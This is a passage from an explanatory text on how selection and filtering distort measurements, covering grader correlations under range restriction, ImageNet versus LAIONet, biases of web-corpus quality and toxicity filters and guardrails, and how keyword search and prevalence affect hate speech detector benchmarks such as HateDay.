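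With r = 0.6 and u = 0.5, this gives 0.3 / √0.73, or about 0.35. If the property has a bell-shaped distribution, keeping the top quarter of items makes u roughly 0.5. Keeping the top tenth makes u 0.41, and a correlation of 0.6 drops to 0.29.

Suppose our company has an automatic grader that scores how serious the faults in a reply are. On a random sample of replies, its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human reviewers' scores. But the company checks the grader only on replies whose human scores lie near the line between acceptable and unacceptable, and the human scores for these hard cases vary half as much. The correlation there is 0.35, though the grader's errors are no larger than before. This figure is a fair measure of how well the grader ranks borderline replies, but it is much too low as a measure of its performance on the whole log, and the company might discard a useful grader.

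*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* reports that the British psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among the people it admitted. A developer makes the same mistake if they find that a harm classifier's score correlates only weakly with failures among the conversations the classifier flagged, and conclude that the score is useless as a filter.

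If the company knows u, it can reverse the formula to estimate the correlation before filtering, as R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* explains for a standard statistics package. This requires the relationship to be linear and, as the CBU statistics Wiki notes, equally accurate in the smaller and larger ranges. The second condition is doubtful for hard cases, because a grader probably makes larger errors on them. If the variance of its errors rose from 0.64 to 1.0 on the hard cases, the observed correlation would be 0.29 and the corrected one 0.51, below the true 0.6.

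The formula also applies only when the company selected directly on one of the two scores being compared. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes this from indirect selection, which uses a third variable related to those scores. Choosing cases because an older model failed on them is indirect selection and needs a different correction.

A set chosen to include more extreme items than usual has the opposite effect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human ratings of chatbot replies with ratings by language models. People rated 300 replies, chosen to spread the scores widely. For guardedness, the correlation between human and model ratings across the 25 chatbots was 0.78 when the models' ratings came from those 300 replies, and 0.63 when they came from all 2,500. The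 paper warns that the wider range raises the correlations for the 300. Some of the gap may also arise because people and models rated the same replies in the first comparison, but their replies only partly overlapped in the second.

Scores can also bunch together without any filter. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), built from Japan's national school assessment, human and automatic grades for different models' written answers in Japanese had a near-zero correlation. The paper attributes this partly to the narrow range of scores, since most models scored near 25% by human marking, but there were also only four questions. The result therefore doesn't show whether the automatic grader was bad.

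The cases that are hard for people to judge may not be the ones that are hard for graders. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates how hard each of a set of summaries was to judge, separately for human raters and for language models. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.28, or 0.22 without the raters whose scores fitted the statistical model poorly. A sample of cases that divide human reviewers may therefore leave out many that are hard for the grader. It also gives no information about errors on easy replies, which make up most of the log.

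### ImageNet rebuilt from captions

A filter that narrows the range of one score may also narrow everything related to that score. The clearest study of this concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures and the main benchmark for image recognition for nearly a decade. Its makers gathered pictures from web searches and paid annotators to look at each one and decide whether it belonged in its class. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) asked what the collection would have looked like if its makers had chosen pictures by their captions alone.

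LAIONet is a subset of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million pictures and accompanying texts from the web. To be included, a picture needed a caption containing a name for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which left 21 million pictures. The caption also had to be close in meaning to the name and dictionary definition of the class. This second requirement removes captions that use the word in another sense. "Puma" is a name for the cougar, but on the web it usually refers to the brand. Further cleaning left 822,000 pictures in 915 classes.

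Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet when every class counted equally. Accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points when common classes counted for more. To measure variety, Shirali and Hardt used CLIP, an OpenAI model that can turn pictures into lists of numbers, to calculate how similar the pictures within each class were. In almost two-thirds of classes, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. The models did worst in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet. They had trouble with pillows that were not rectangular, boletes (a kind of mushroom) in a frying pan, and statues of Egyptian cats.

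Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to the information available to each selection. A caption contains much less information than a picture, so a rule based only on the caption is unlikely to favor one kind of pillow over another. They call the caption an information bottleneck. An annotator who sees the picture can reject it for looking unusual, even if it shows a pillow. Three tests support this account.

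One test uses ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of ImageNet's test set. It has three versions, in which an average of 73%, 85% and 93% of annotators had accepted each picture. The version with the least agreement was about as varied as LAIONet, and the versions became more like the original ImageNet as agreement rose. This is the most direct of the tests, because the strictness of human selection changes while the source of the pictures stays much the same.

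Another test uses the original captions, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet. Most captions matched their class well, but a sizeable minority did not, and on average those were closer in meaning to at least 5% of the other classes than to their own. Something other than the text must have helped those pictures get selected. For the last test, Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for the captions most similar to ImageNet's. The pictures they found were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of classes. However, many ImageNet captions had no close match in LAION. Stricter matching made the new pictures look more like ImageNet, so better matches might shrink the gap further.

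### Does selecting on less information work?

Shirali and Hardt advise anyone who wants a varied dataset to choose items by a short description instead of by the full item. There is good evidence that this preserves variety, but some of the added variety may come from wrong labels. For example, a picture of a brass instrument in a class meant for brass memorial plaques lowers both the similarity within the class and the measured accuracy. Shirali and Hardt show such cases for "brass" and for "grille", which in ImageNet means the front of a car. The ImageNetV2 test has a similar weakness, because pictures that fewer annotators accepted are more likely to be mislabeled as well as unusual.

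They give three replies. Only a small fraction of classes had very large drops in accuracy. Keeping only the 50 best-matching captions in each class still left a drop of 7 to 10 points. And CLIP's accuracy as a classifier differed by only about 2% between the two datasets, so the new pictures do not seem to be harder or more often wrong. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because LAION's makers had already used CLIP to remove pictures that did not match their text. That filtering also means that the pictures themselves had some influence on what LAIONet could contain.

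Captions have their own bias. People rarely mention the pillows in a photograph of a bedroom, but a shop selling a pillow always does, so selecting images by caption would favour product photographs even though the rule uses only the text. Shirali and Hardt expect such effects to be small because they did not search for visual descriptions, but this is an assumption.

The company faces the same choice when it wants conversations about medicine overdoses. Suppose the log holds 3,000 direct questions and 2,000 indirect ones, such as the Lisbon woman's question about her mother's heart medicine. The company could run a classifier on each whole conversation, or keep every conversation that mentions a medicine.

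| | Blunt questions kept | Oblique questions kept | Other conversations kept | Precision | Oblique share of the overdose questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 2,700 | 300 | 150 | 95% | 10% |
| Names a medicine | 2,100 | 1,400 | 6,500 | 35% | 40% |

The simpler rule preserves the true mixture of 60% blunt and 40% oblique questions, but nearly two-thirds of what it keeps is about something else. It preserves the mixture only because blunt and oblique questions in this example are equally likely to name a medicine. If worried relatives tended to write "her heart pills" instead of the medicine's name, the rule would drop their questions too.

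Reviewers can then read the 10,000 conversations and remove the 6,500 that do not belong. If they also remove questions whose purpose they cannot tell, they will mostly be removing oblique ones, and the set will narrow again for the same reason ImageNet did. The company can avoid this by having reviewers label such questions "unclear" and leave them in.

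## Whose text quality and toxicity filters remove from web corpora

Developers of language models discard most of the web text they collect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl remains after some standard filters. A filter for English left 28.2% of the text. RefinedWeb, a published set of rules that includes an English filter, left 13%. Adding deduplication and a quality classifier left 2.1%. Several research groups have checked which subjects and authors such filters remove most often. Most of the filters they examined either match words against a list or score each page with a classifier.

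### Blocklists

A blocklist filter drops every page that contains a word on a list of forbidden words, whatever the context. C4, a widely used training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, was filtered with a list of sexual vocabulary known as the Shutterstock list.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues studied the effects of C4's blocklist in 2021. According to the summary of their findings in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), lists of this kind remove non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, as well as harmless mentions of body parts and identities. A support page for lesbian teenagers may share a listed word with a pornographic site, and the filter can't tell them apart.

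Blocklists also remove long pages more often than short ones. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a listed word, independently of the others, the filter drops about 10% of ten-sentence pages and about 40% of fifty-sentence pages. Subjects that people usually discuss at length will therefore lose a larger share of their pages than subjects they discuss briefly, even if the listed words are equally common in both.

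### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier compares web pages with a reference set, a collection of text that the developer considers good. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer chooses a reference set, such as Wikipedia articles, books or educational pages, and takes an equal number of ordinary web pages.
2. A program turns each document into a list of numbers (384 of them in their experiments).
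3. The developer fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to these lists. For any new document it gives a score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the document came from the reference set.
4. The developer scores a sample of web pages to see how the scores are distributed, then sets the threshold that keeps the desired share, such as the top 10%.

Some developers replace the fixed threshold with a random draw. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI gave higher-scoring pages a better chance of selection but still kept some low-scoring ones.

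Nobody judges individual web pages in this procedure. The score only measures whether a page looks more like the reference set or more like the rest of the web. For a perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of each, the score is:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) is the share of documents of kind x in the reference set, and p_web(x) is their share of the web. In an invented example, recipes make up 10% of both collections, so they score 0.5. Chess problems make up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web, so they score 0.99. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the chess problems and drops every recipe, even though the reference set has ten times as many recipes.

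The filtered text therefore doesn't necessarily resemble the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training small language models on increasingly strict selections of web text and measuring how well each model predicted the reference set. For most reference sets, predictions improved at first as the filter became stricter, then got worse. For two, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

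The researchers then sorted one of these reference sets into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, the models improved steadily on the top group and became much worse on the bottom one. The filter had favoured the part of the reference set that was least like the web. Using prediction to measure resemblance assumes that a model has learned its training text perfectly, which small models don't do. However, the researchers' maps of the documents show the same pattern.

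A classifier can also use features unrelated to quality. The documents in OpenOrca, one of the reference sets, are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on it gave short pages higher scores. Nait Saada and colleagues removed the shortest documents from the reference set, but the bias remained. It disappeared only when they also chose shorter web pages for the comparison.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

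In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description. Their reference set combined Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The rebuilt filter correctly classified about 92% of new documents as either reference text or ordinary web text.

"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" applied a replica of GPT-3's quality filter to 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers cover similar subjects across the country, and researchers can use a school's location to look up the wealth and education levels of its area. The collection includes only schools that used a particular website template, so it isn't a random sample.

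Average scores were higher for schools in places with more expensive homes, more college graduates and fewer rural residents. The correlations were modest, between 0.27 and 0.30 in size. In a regression on 968 of the schools, with the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Doubling local home values was associated with a score 1 point higher, as was a 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

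An article's subject made a much larger difference. Among opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The comparison of schools did not adjust for subject, so some of the rural gap may come from what the students wrote about. These differences in scores also don't measure how many articles a filter keeps. With a gap of 7 points, a filter could remove many rural articles or very few, depending on how many score near the threshold.

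The filter's scores had little to do with other kinds of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. For essays from an English-language examination, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more, with answers to a question about advertising scoring 67 points higher than answers to the baseline question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Removing spam and broken pages is a reasonable aim, but if that is all the filter is meant to do, "high quality" is a misleading name for the text it keeps.

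### Ten filters and 10.3 million websites

The school study covers one filter and one kind of writing. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites. They chose sites with an "about" page, which often names the owner's occupation and location. They used these pages to infer each site's topic, whether it belonged to a person or an organization, and where it came from, then ran the filters on another page from the same site.

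They simulated two cuts for each filter that produces scores. The strict cut kept only the top 10% of pages, and the mild cut removed only the bottom 10%. A filter unrelated to topic would keep 10% of every topic under the strict cut and remove 10% of every topic under the mild cut. The table gives the topics with the most extreme results for four classifiers that differ only in their reference sets.

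| Reference set | Kept most by the strict cut | Removed most by the mild cut |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28%) | Personal blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26%) | Cleaning services (22%) |

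The strict cut keeps 26% of research and university pages but only 10% of pages overall, so by the selection formula, the research and university share of the dataset is multiplied by 2.6. The mild cut removes 22% of cleaning-service pages and 10% of pages overall, which reduces the cleaning-service share by only about an eighth. The filtering that left 2.1% of Mohri and colleagues' sample is much closer to the strict cut.

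As with topics, the share of pages removed varies by occupation. With the classifier based on Reddit links, the strict cut kept 43% of pages from game developers' sites, while the mild cut removed 31% of pages from home inspectors' sites. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on average, but the relationship was weak.

Lucy and colleagues found that Gopher, a set of rules about length, repetition and common words, removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. They had expected it to remove a smaller share of organizations' pages, since organizations can pay editors. Many organizations' sites were shops, whose pages consist mainly of product names and pictures. The same rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 19% from legal sites.

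Filters that check whether a page is in English removed pages from some regions at higher rates than others. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of this gap, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a low-scoring cluster about industrial equipment. But Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after adjustment for topic and length. Some had the same text in two languages, and in others the filters misclassified English with many foreign names as another language. Scores had no significant relationship with a country's gross domestic product.

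### Pictures and their captions

In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues examined how CLIP filtering changes DataComp, a benchmark for building picture datasets. They used CLIP to score how well each of 12.8 million pictures matched its caption, and kept the top 30% of pairs. LAION's makers also used CLIP filtering.

CLIP was trained on English captions, and English captions passed the filter most often. They made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000 captions, and 48% of them passed, which raised their share to about 57% of the filtered dataset. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. This effect resembles that of a blocklist, although CLIP was not trained to recognize offensive text.

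Hong and colleagues also looked for "exclusion amplification", where a filter removes more from groups that were already scarce. They used Amazon's face-analysis software to find about 11,000 pictures containing a single face. The software labelled 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more after.

The pattern did not hold for race. Another automatic method labelled two-thirds of the faces white, but pictures labelled Black or Latino passed the filter more often than those labelled white. Pictures labelled Asian passed least often. Automatic labelling makes more mistakes for some groups than for others, which may explain some of these differences.

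### The 2026 audit of toxicity filters

Stranisci and colleagues examined filters meant to remove hateful or sexual content from training text. They compared these filters with guardrail models, which are language models that label a released chatbot's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. They searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl for sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin, and ran four filters and three guardrails on individual sentences.

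| System | What it is | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock | List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma | Toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Classifier for abusive language | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | Guardrail from Meta | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail from an academic benchmark | 33.0% | 48.1% |
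| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail from Alibaba | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalized groups too often. Their figures for transgender mentions support this for the three guardrails but for only one of the four filters, the Shutterstock list. The guardrails and the Shutterstock list also flagged sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men, while the other filters flagged the two at nearly the same rate. The Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

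The percentages in the table are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text. Stranisci and colleagues say that they calculated them on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. That description doesn't quite fit the results, because the four filters' rates for each group would then add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%. Whatever the exact base was, it had a high proportion of suspect sentences. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails each classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%.

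Selecting only flagged sentences can also distort comparisons between groups, as selecting only admitted patients did in Berkson's hospital example. A sentence flagged for a sexual word may not contain a slur. This may partly explain why Hatebase's rate is lower for transgender mentions, although Stranisci and colleagues attribute it to Hatebase's lack of anti-transgender slurs.

The audit's most extreme result was for sentences mentioning Central America. Shutterstock flagged 99.3% of them and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma flagged only 8.1%. One possible explanation is that a few pornographic or spam sites supplied many nearly identical sentences. The confidence intervals would not reveal this because they assume that every sentence is independent.

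Two linguistics student interns also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma flagged a sentence explaining how to examine a wart, but one student wanted to keep it because people with warts might need the information.

These figures don't show that nearly nine in ten removals from the web are mistakes, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students would probably have removed more of a random sample of flagged sentences, since sentences that every system flags are probably more often harmful. The researchers also asked the students to weigh the harm of removing a sentence against the harm of keeping it, which is a different question from whether it is toxic.

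The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, but some of that agreement is expected by chance because both kept most sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. That value implies that the students would have agreed on about 72% of the sentences by chance. Stranisci and colleagues treat the exercise as a first pass. It is good evidence that these systems flag a lot of text that some readers consider harmless, but weak evidence for the exact percentages.

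### A better model or a portrait of the web

Developers can accept these findings and still defend their filters, because a training corpus is meant to produce a useful model, not to describe the web. A representative sample of the web would be full of spam, menus and repeated privacy notices. The audits measured which text the filters removed, but did not compare models trained with and without that text to see who was worse off. Lucy and colleagues add that some authors would rather not have their writing used at all.

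There is good evidence that quality filters help. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, small models trained on more strictly filtered text generally answered more questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. Filtering even improved on text that a classifier had already selected. The researchers first used a reference set to pick the best 20% of a web corpus, which gave them as much "high-quality" text as they needed. A model trained on that text scored 50.1%. They then used the same text as the reference set for a second, stricter filter, and a model trained on the result scored 53.8%. They attribute the benefit mainly to removing bad text, and advise against using filters to select a tiny "golden" set.

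This defence seems right about the purpose of training data, but "better" depends on the tests that developers choose. Nait Saada and colleagues found that no reference set was best for every task. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about CLIP filtering, which its designers judged by measures such as accuracy on ImageNet. A school science test does not measure whether a model has become worse at discussing transgender health. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Albert Xu and others, which found that removing text that mentioned an identity could make a model work less well for people with that identity.

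Filtering may also become less useful as models grow. Mohri and colleagues compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with five filtered versions of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version until more training stopped helping, repeating the text if necessary. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions.

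Large models learned almost as well when the researchers added random strings of letters to the sample. Adding web pages with the words in shuffled order even improved the large models after enough training, presumably because a shuffled page still shows which words occur together. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can keep bad text from interfering with what it learns from good text, while a small model lacks the capacity.

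Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited. When they repeated the comparison between unfiltered text and RefinedWeb on larger samples, up to 10 billion tokens, the unfiltered text needed many more passes to outperform RefinedWeb. They estimate that training on a full Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, 2,000 times their figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current training runs. This estimate extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times as large as any they tested.

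If the estimate is right, the case for filtering to improve performance will weaken with time, and developers will have less reason to accept the exclusions the audits found. Restoring the removed text would not make the corpus representative of everyone who writes, because Common Crawl itself covers only part of that population.

### Test sets drawn from a filtered corpus

The argument for filtering training data does not apply to test sets, because an error rate measured on a random sample of a filtered corpus holds only for pages that passed the filter.

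Suppose a team wants to know how often a new toxicity classifier wrongly flags harmless web pages. Suppose also that 2% of harmless pages discuss sex or gender using a word on a blocklist, and that the classifier wrongly flags 30% of those pages and 1% of the other harmless pages. Its true error rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.6%. If the team samples pages at random from a corpus already filtered with the blocklist, it will find an error rate of 1%. Neither a larger sample nor weighting would correct this, because the removed pages had no chance of being sampled.

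The example assumes that the classifier makes its mistakes on the same pages that the blocklist removes. Stranisci and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. Cohen's kappa between the Shutterstock list and two of the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, was about 0.50, much higher than for any other filter. Testing either guardrail on text filtered with that list would leave out many of the sentences the guardrail is likely to flag, including harmless ones.

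The audits also started with data that had already been filtered. Lucy and colleagues tested English filters only on pages that one English filter had scored above 0.5. This excluded the lowest-scoring pages, so the regional differences over all English pages may be larger than the ones they report. Hong and colleagues started after DataComp's makers had used software to remove pictures and captions classified as sexual or toxic. If that step removed more captions about gay and transgender people, the total loss for these groups is greater than the loss from CLIP filtering alone.

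The combined effect of several filters is hard to predict from separate tests, because it depends on whether they remove the same pages. Suppose each of two filters removes 20% of one group's pages and 10% of another's. If both remove exactly the same pages, 80% of the first group's pages and 90% of the second's remain. If the second filter instead removes those proportions of the pages left by the first, 64% and 81% remain. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and note that developers normally combine them.

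Mohri and colleagues used three main test sets. Two were filtered web text (C4 and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages), and a language model wrote the third. Models trained on unfiltered text did better even on these tests, which should have favoured filtering, and this makes the main result more convincing. But the tests don't show how much the unfiltered text improved the models' handling of the kinds of pages that filters remove. Measuring that would require a test set of unfiltered Common Crawl pages.

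## Test sets found by searching for rare harmful content

Researchers who want to test a hate speech detector need hundreds or thousands of hateful posts, and such posts are rare. In one large random sample of tweets, about 0.7% were hateful, or one in about 143. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) paid about 51 cents to have three people label each tweet. At that price, random sampling costs about $73 per hateful tweet. Their search raised the share of hateful tweets to 14%, which cuts the cost to under $4.

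Hate seems to be rarer still in chat logs. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that a word list for hate flagged about 0.010% of users' messages to chatbots, or 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be higher, because a word list misses hate that people express in ordinary words. At 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 240,000 messages would contain about 24 hateful ones. Most researchers therefore search first and label only what the search returns.

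### What a keyword search leaves out

The simplest search uses a list of slurs and insults. Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, compiled seven public Twitter datasets, all collected by keyword or hashtag. The share of hateful tweets ranged from 5.8% to 31.6% across the datasets. These shares depend on the search terms, although Zhang and Luo wrote that the datasets "reflect the real nature of data imbalance in this domain".

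Rahman and colleagues divide hateful posts into those that contain a word from the search list and those that don't, which they call region C1. A keyword search never retrieves posts from C1, no matter how many of its results the researchers label. One of their examples is a tweet mocking Republicans for getting nothing done while holding all three branches of government. Many readers would call that ordinary political mockery, but the researchers' definition of hate includes derogatory language about people's ideology. The size of C1 therefore depends on how researchers define hate.

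A keyword search can also fill a dataset with the posts of a few people. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy built a widely used dataset of tweets in 2016 by searching for 17 terms. Rahman and colleagues cite a later analysis that found one user wrote 96% of the dataset's racist tweets and another wrote 44% of its sexist ones. A detector could do well on this dataset by learning to recognize those two users' tweets.

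### Pooling the results of several classifiers

Rahman and colleagues' remedy comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Nobody can read millions of documents to find every one relevant to a query, so for decades the evaluators at TREC, a US government programme for testing search systems, have run several systems on the same query, pooled the top results from each, and had people judge only the pool. A document that one system misses still enters the pool if another finds it.

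Rahman and colleagues applied this method to about 13.6 million English tweets, which they had collected at random, without keywords, in May and June 2017. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five earlier hate speech datasets, for 25 models in total. A tweet entered the pool if at least one model scored it above a threshold. The researchers then drew tweets for labelling at random from the pool instead of taking the highest-scoring ones, because those contained fewer kinds of hate.

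Of the labelled tweets, 14.1% were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from a standard list, there were another 14.6 that did not. A dataset built only from those keywords has none of these, and an earlier dataset that combined keywords with random sampling had 10.4 per 100.

Pooling therefore does reach into C1, but these figures don't show how far, because nobody knows the ratio among all the hateful tweets in the collection. Researchers had used keyword searches to collect at least four of the five training datasets, so the 25 models had learned to recognise hate mainly from posts with listed words. A tweet that all 25 scored below the threshold could not be selected. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that using more models, and more varied ones, reduces it.

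They also trained detectors on part of the pooled data and tested them on the rest. The best detector, based on the language model BERT, found 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets that contained a listed word, but only 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets is a very small sample. Earlier models had already scored all fifteen as suspicious, so the detector may do even worse on the rest of C1.

### HateDay

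A random sample avoids these gaps if someone can pay for enough labels. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. To compare places that share a language, they drew another 20,000 each from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, where people tweet mainly in English, for a total of 240,000.

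Three annotators labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. A hateful tweet attacks or threatens people because of a characteristic such as their religion, gender or politics. An offensive tweet contains insults or swearing but no such attack or threat. The annotators practised on older datasets until they agreed well enough. On the real tweets, most of which were plainly neutral, all three agreed 93.4% of the time.

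The share of tweets that were hateful averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets ranged from 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French to 19 times as common in Portuguese.

The researchers then tested detectors that anyone could use, including hate speech models from the website Hugging Face, the commercial service Perspective, and two small general-purpose language models. They measured *average precision*, which summarises how well a detector ranks posts. Calculating it involves sorting the posts from highest to lowest score, working out the precision of the list down to each hateful post, and averaging the results. A detector that ranks every hateful post above every other post gets 100%.

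The detectors' average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 87.2% on HateCheck, a collection of posts that researchers wrote to test how detectors handle known difficulties.

Results also differed by language. The best detector for each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The best detector scored 37.7% for French but only 10.1% for English, even though English has the most labelled data.

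The targets of hate varied too. Political groups were the target of 66% of hate in German and none in Arabic. In India, 41% of hate was religious, mostly against Muslims. In eight of the 12 samples, political hate was much more common than in academic datasets. In ten of the 12, it was also over-represented among the hateful tweets that detectors missed. Detectors did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people attacked (correlation of 0.76 across the samples). The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance.

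### How much of the gap comes from prevalence

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate how well detectors work in practice. For anyone planning to run one on Twitter, this is right. But part of the drop would occur even if the detectors handled every kind of post equally well in both places, because precision depends on prevalence, as it did for the company's harm classifier:

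precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. If 300 of 1,000 posts are hateful, it flags 240 of them and 14 of the other 700, so its precision is 94.5%. If only 7 of the 1,000 are hateful, it flags on average 5.6 of them and about 20 of the other 993, so its precision is 22%.

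Average precision also depends on prevalence, because a detector that ranks posts at random gets a score roughly equal to the proportion of hateful posts in the test set. One of the English models scored 0.6% on HateDay, where about 0.4% of English tweets were hateful, so it did little better than chance. It scored 21.7% on academic datasets and 65.9% on HateCheck, but these higher scores may mostly reflect the higher proportion of hateful posts in those test sets.

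Prevalence also affects comparisons between places. The table shows the best detector's score divided by the prevalence, for the samples whose prevalence the paper gives as a number.

| Sample | Best average precision | Prevalence of hate | Score as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 42.9% | 1.7% | about 25 |
| Nigeria | 30.9% | 0.3% | about 100 |
| German | 19.3% | 1.0% | about 20 |
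| United States | 12.3% | 0.5% | about 25 |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 0.3% | about 35 |
| English | 10.1% | 0.4% | about 25 |
| Kenya | 9.1% | 0.16% | about 60 |

India's score is more than three times that of the United States, but both are about 25 times the chance level. Dividing by the chance level is a crude correction, since no score can exceed 100% and most of the prevalences are rounded, but it makes the detectors' performance in India look much less remarkable. Tonneau and colleagues explain India's high score partly by how well its academic datasets match the hate people post there. They mention the lower prevalence in the English and American samples only as a reason to trust those scores less, but lower prevalence also directly reduces the scores.

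The other cause of the gap is a different mix of content. Offensive tweets made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample, because they share swear words and insults with hateful ones. Some neutral tweets also scored highly because they quoted someone else's hate. A detector's false positive rate depends on the kind of harmless post, and its recall depends on the kind of hate, so both overall rates change when the mix changes.

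A random sample isn't necessarily harder to classify than a keyword dataset, because a keyword search for insults also collects many insulting posts that are not hateful. In Rahman and colleagues' test data, the BERT detector wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless tweets that contained a listed word and less than 4% of those that didn't. Since most ordinary tweets contain no listed word, the false positive rate could well be lower on a random sample than on a keyword dataset. Precision could still fall, because a random sample contains so much less hate.

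HateDay cannot fully separate the two causes. That would require the detectors' recall and false positive rates on both kinds of data, or a new test on academic datasets with enough hateful posts removed that only 0.7% of the remaining posts were hateful.

However, the paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of prevalence. In most samples, the 1% of tweets that the best detector scored highest contained 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets, and the top 10% contained 70% to 90%. At the midpoints of these ranges, precision is 21% for the top 1% and about 6% for the top 10%. If 30% of tweets were hateful and the detector's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be 94% and 78%. Prevalence alone could therefore produce a gap at least as large as the one between HateDay and the academic datasets.

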